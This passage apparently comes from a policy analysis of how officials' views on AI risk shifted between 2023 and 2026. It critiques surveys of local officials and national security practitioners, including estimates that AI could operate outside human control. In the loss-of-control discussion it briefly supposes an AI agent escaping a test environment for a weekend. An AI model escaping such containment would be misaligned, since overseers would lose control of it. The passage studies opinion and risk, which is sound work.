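The moves away from caution were spread from late 2023 to early 2026, so no single event or election can account for all of them. The moves back towards caution all came in September 2026, within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. This timing suggests that the first change had several causes and the second had one main trigger.

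Some of these changes were smaller than they look. Kraus calls Polis's support for a moratorium "telling", but the AI law Polis signed was mainly about discrimination by systems that help make decisions such as hiring, and he put his reservations in writing when he signed it. Air Street Press contrasts Amodei's warning to Congress in 2023 with the optimistic essay he published a year later. But the hearing was about AI's risks and the essay was about its benefits, so he would have stressed different things even if his views had not changed.

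The table also leaves out people whose views did not change. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal worried about loss of control in 2023 and still did in 2025, while Marc Andreessen dismissed the danger in 2023 and saw DeepSeek as a reason to compete harder. A list of people who changed can show that opinions or public positions shifted without new people replacing the old ones, but not what proportion of the elite shifted.

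### Surveys of officials

Confidential surveys can reveal private beliefs better than speeches do. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022, and 504 a year later. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI to have negative effects overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%, while the share who expected positive effects fell from 37% to 22%.

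ChatGPT was released between the two waves, and the second wave took place soon after the open letter calling for a pause. Hatz and colleagues accept that other events in those months could have contributed. The results nonetheless suggest that the alarm of 2023 reached Republicans well outside Washington. The most widely expected harm was more surveillance (83%), followed by misinformation (69%), and the results do not show fear of extinction in particular.

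The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed a very different group between 30 April and 15 July 2026. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and received 111 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals and former senior officials of the National Security Council.

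Respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, which suggests more disagreement than consensus. Even so, 87% put the chance at 10% or higher.

Respondents thought a catastrophe much less likely than a loss of control. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than ten million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many must therefore have imagined a loss of control that people would survive, and perhaps reverse. They may also have disagreed about what counts as a loss of control, such as whether an AI agent that escapes from a test for a weekend would qualify.

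The institute's most striking result is based on only the 56 respondents who gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61% of them rated the risk at or above their limit, with 45% putting it in a higher range and 16% in the same range. That is about 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample, but the foreword, by Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, attributes this view to a majority of all respondents.

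*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead researcher, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the median response of 33% does not support that.

The sample probably leans towards people who take AI risk seriously. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI are more likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering a survey about it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people interested in these risks.

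According to Mauro, the survey opened just after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the later incidents would have influenced the results. The answers are therefore evidence of serious concern among security specialists before those incidents, though Mythos may already have raised it.

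These specialists were also worried about China. They ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three threats more often than any other threat (72%), compared with 39% for people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. But 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and only 7% thought it would reduce that risk. In written answers, some emphasised winning the competition, while others wanted to shift resources to arms control.

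Their answers contrast with official policy at the time. In a January 2026 strategy that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, the Pentagon stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department can adopt a position that many of its advisers disagree with, so its documents don't reliably show what those advisers believe.

The two surveys cannot show whether officials became more or less worried after 2023. One covers local politicians and the other mostly national security specialists chosen through professional contacts. Hatz and colleagues asked about regulation and AI's overall effects, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for probabilities of specific disasters. A local official who expected AI to do more harm than good in 2023 might have put the chance of losing control of AI at 1% or 50%. The surveys also leave a gap from mid-2023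 to April 2026, when most of the change in official language took place.
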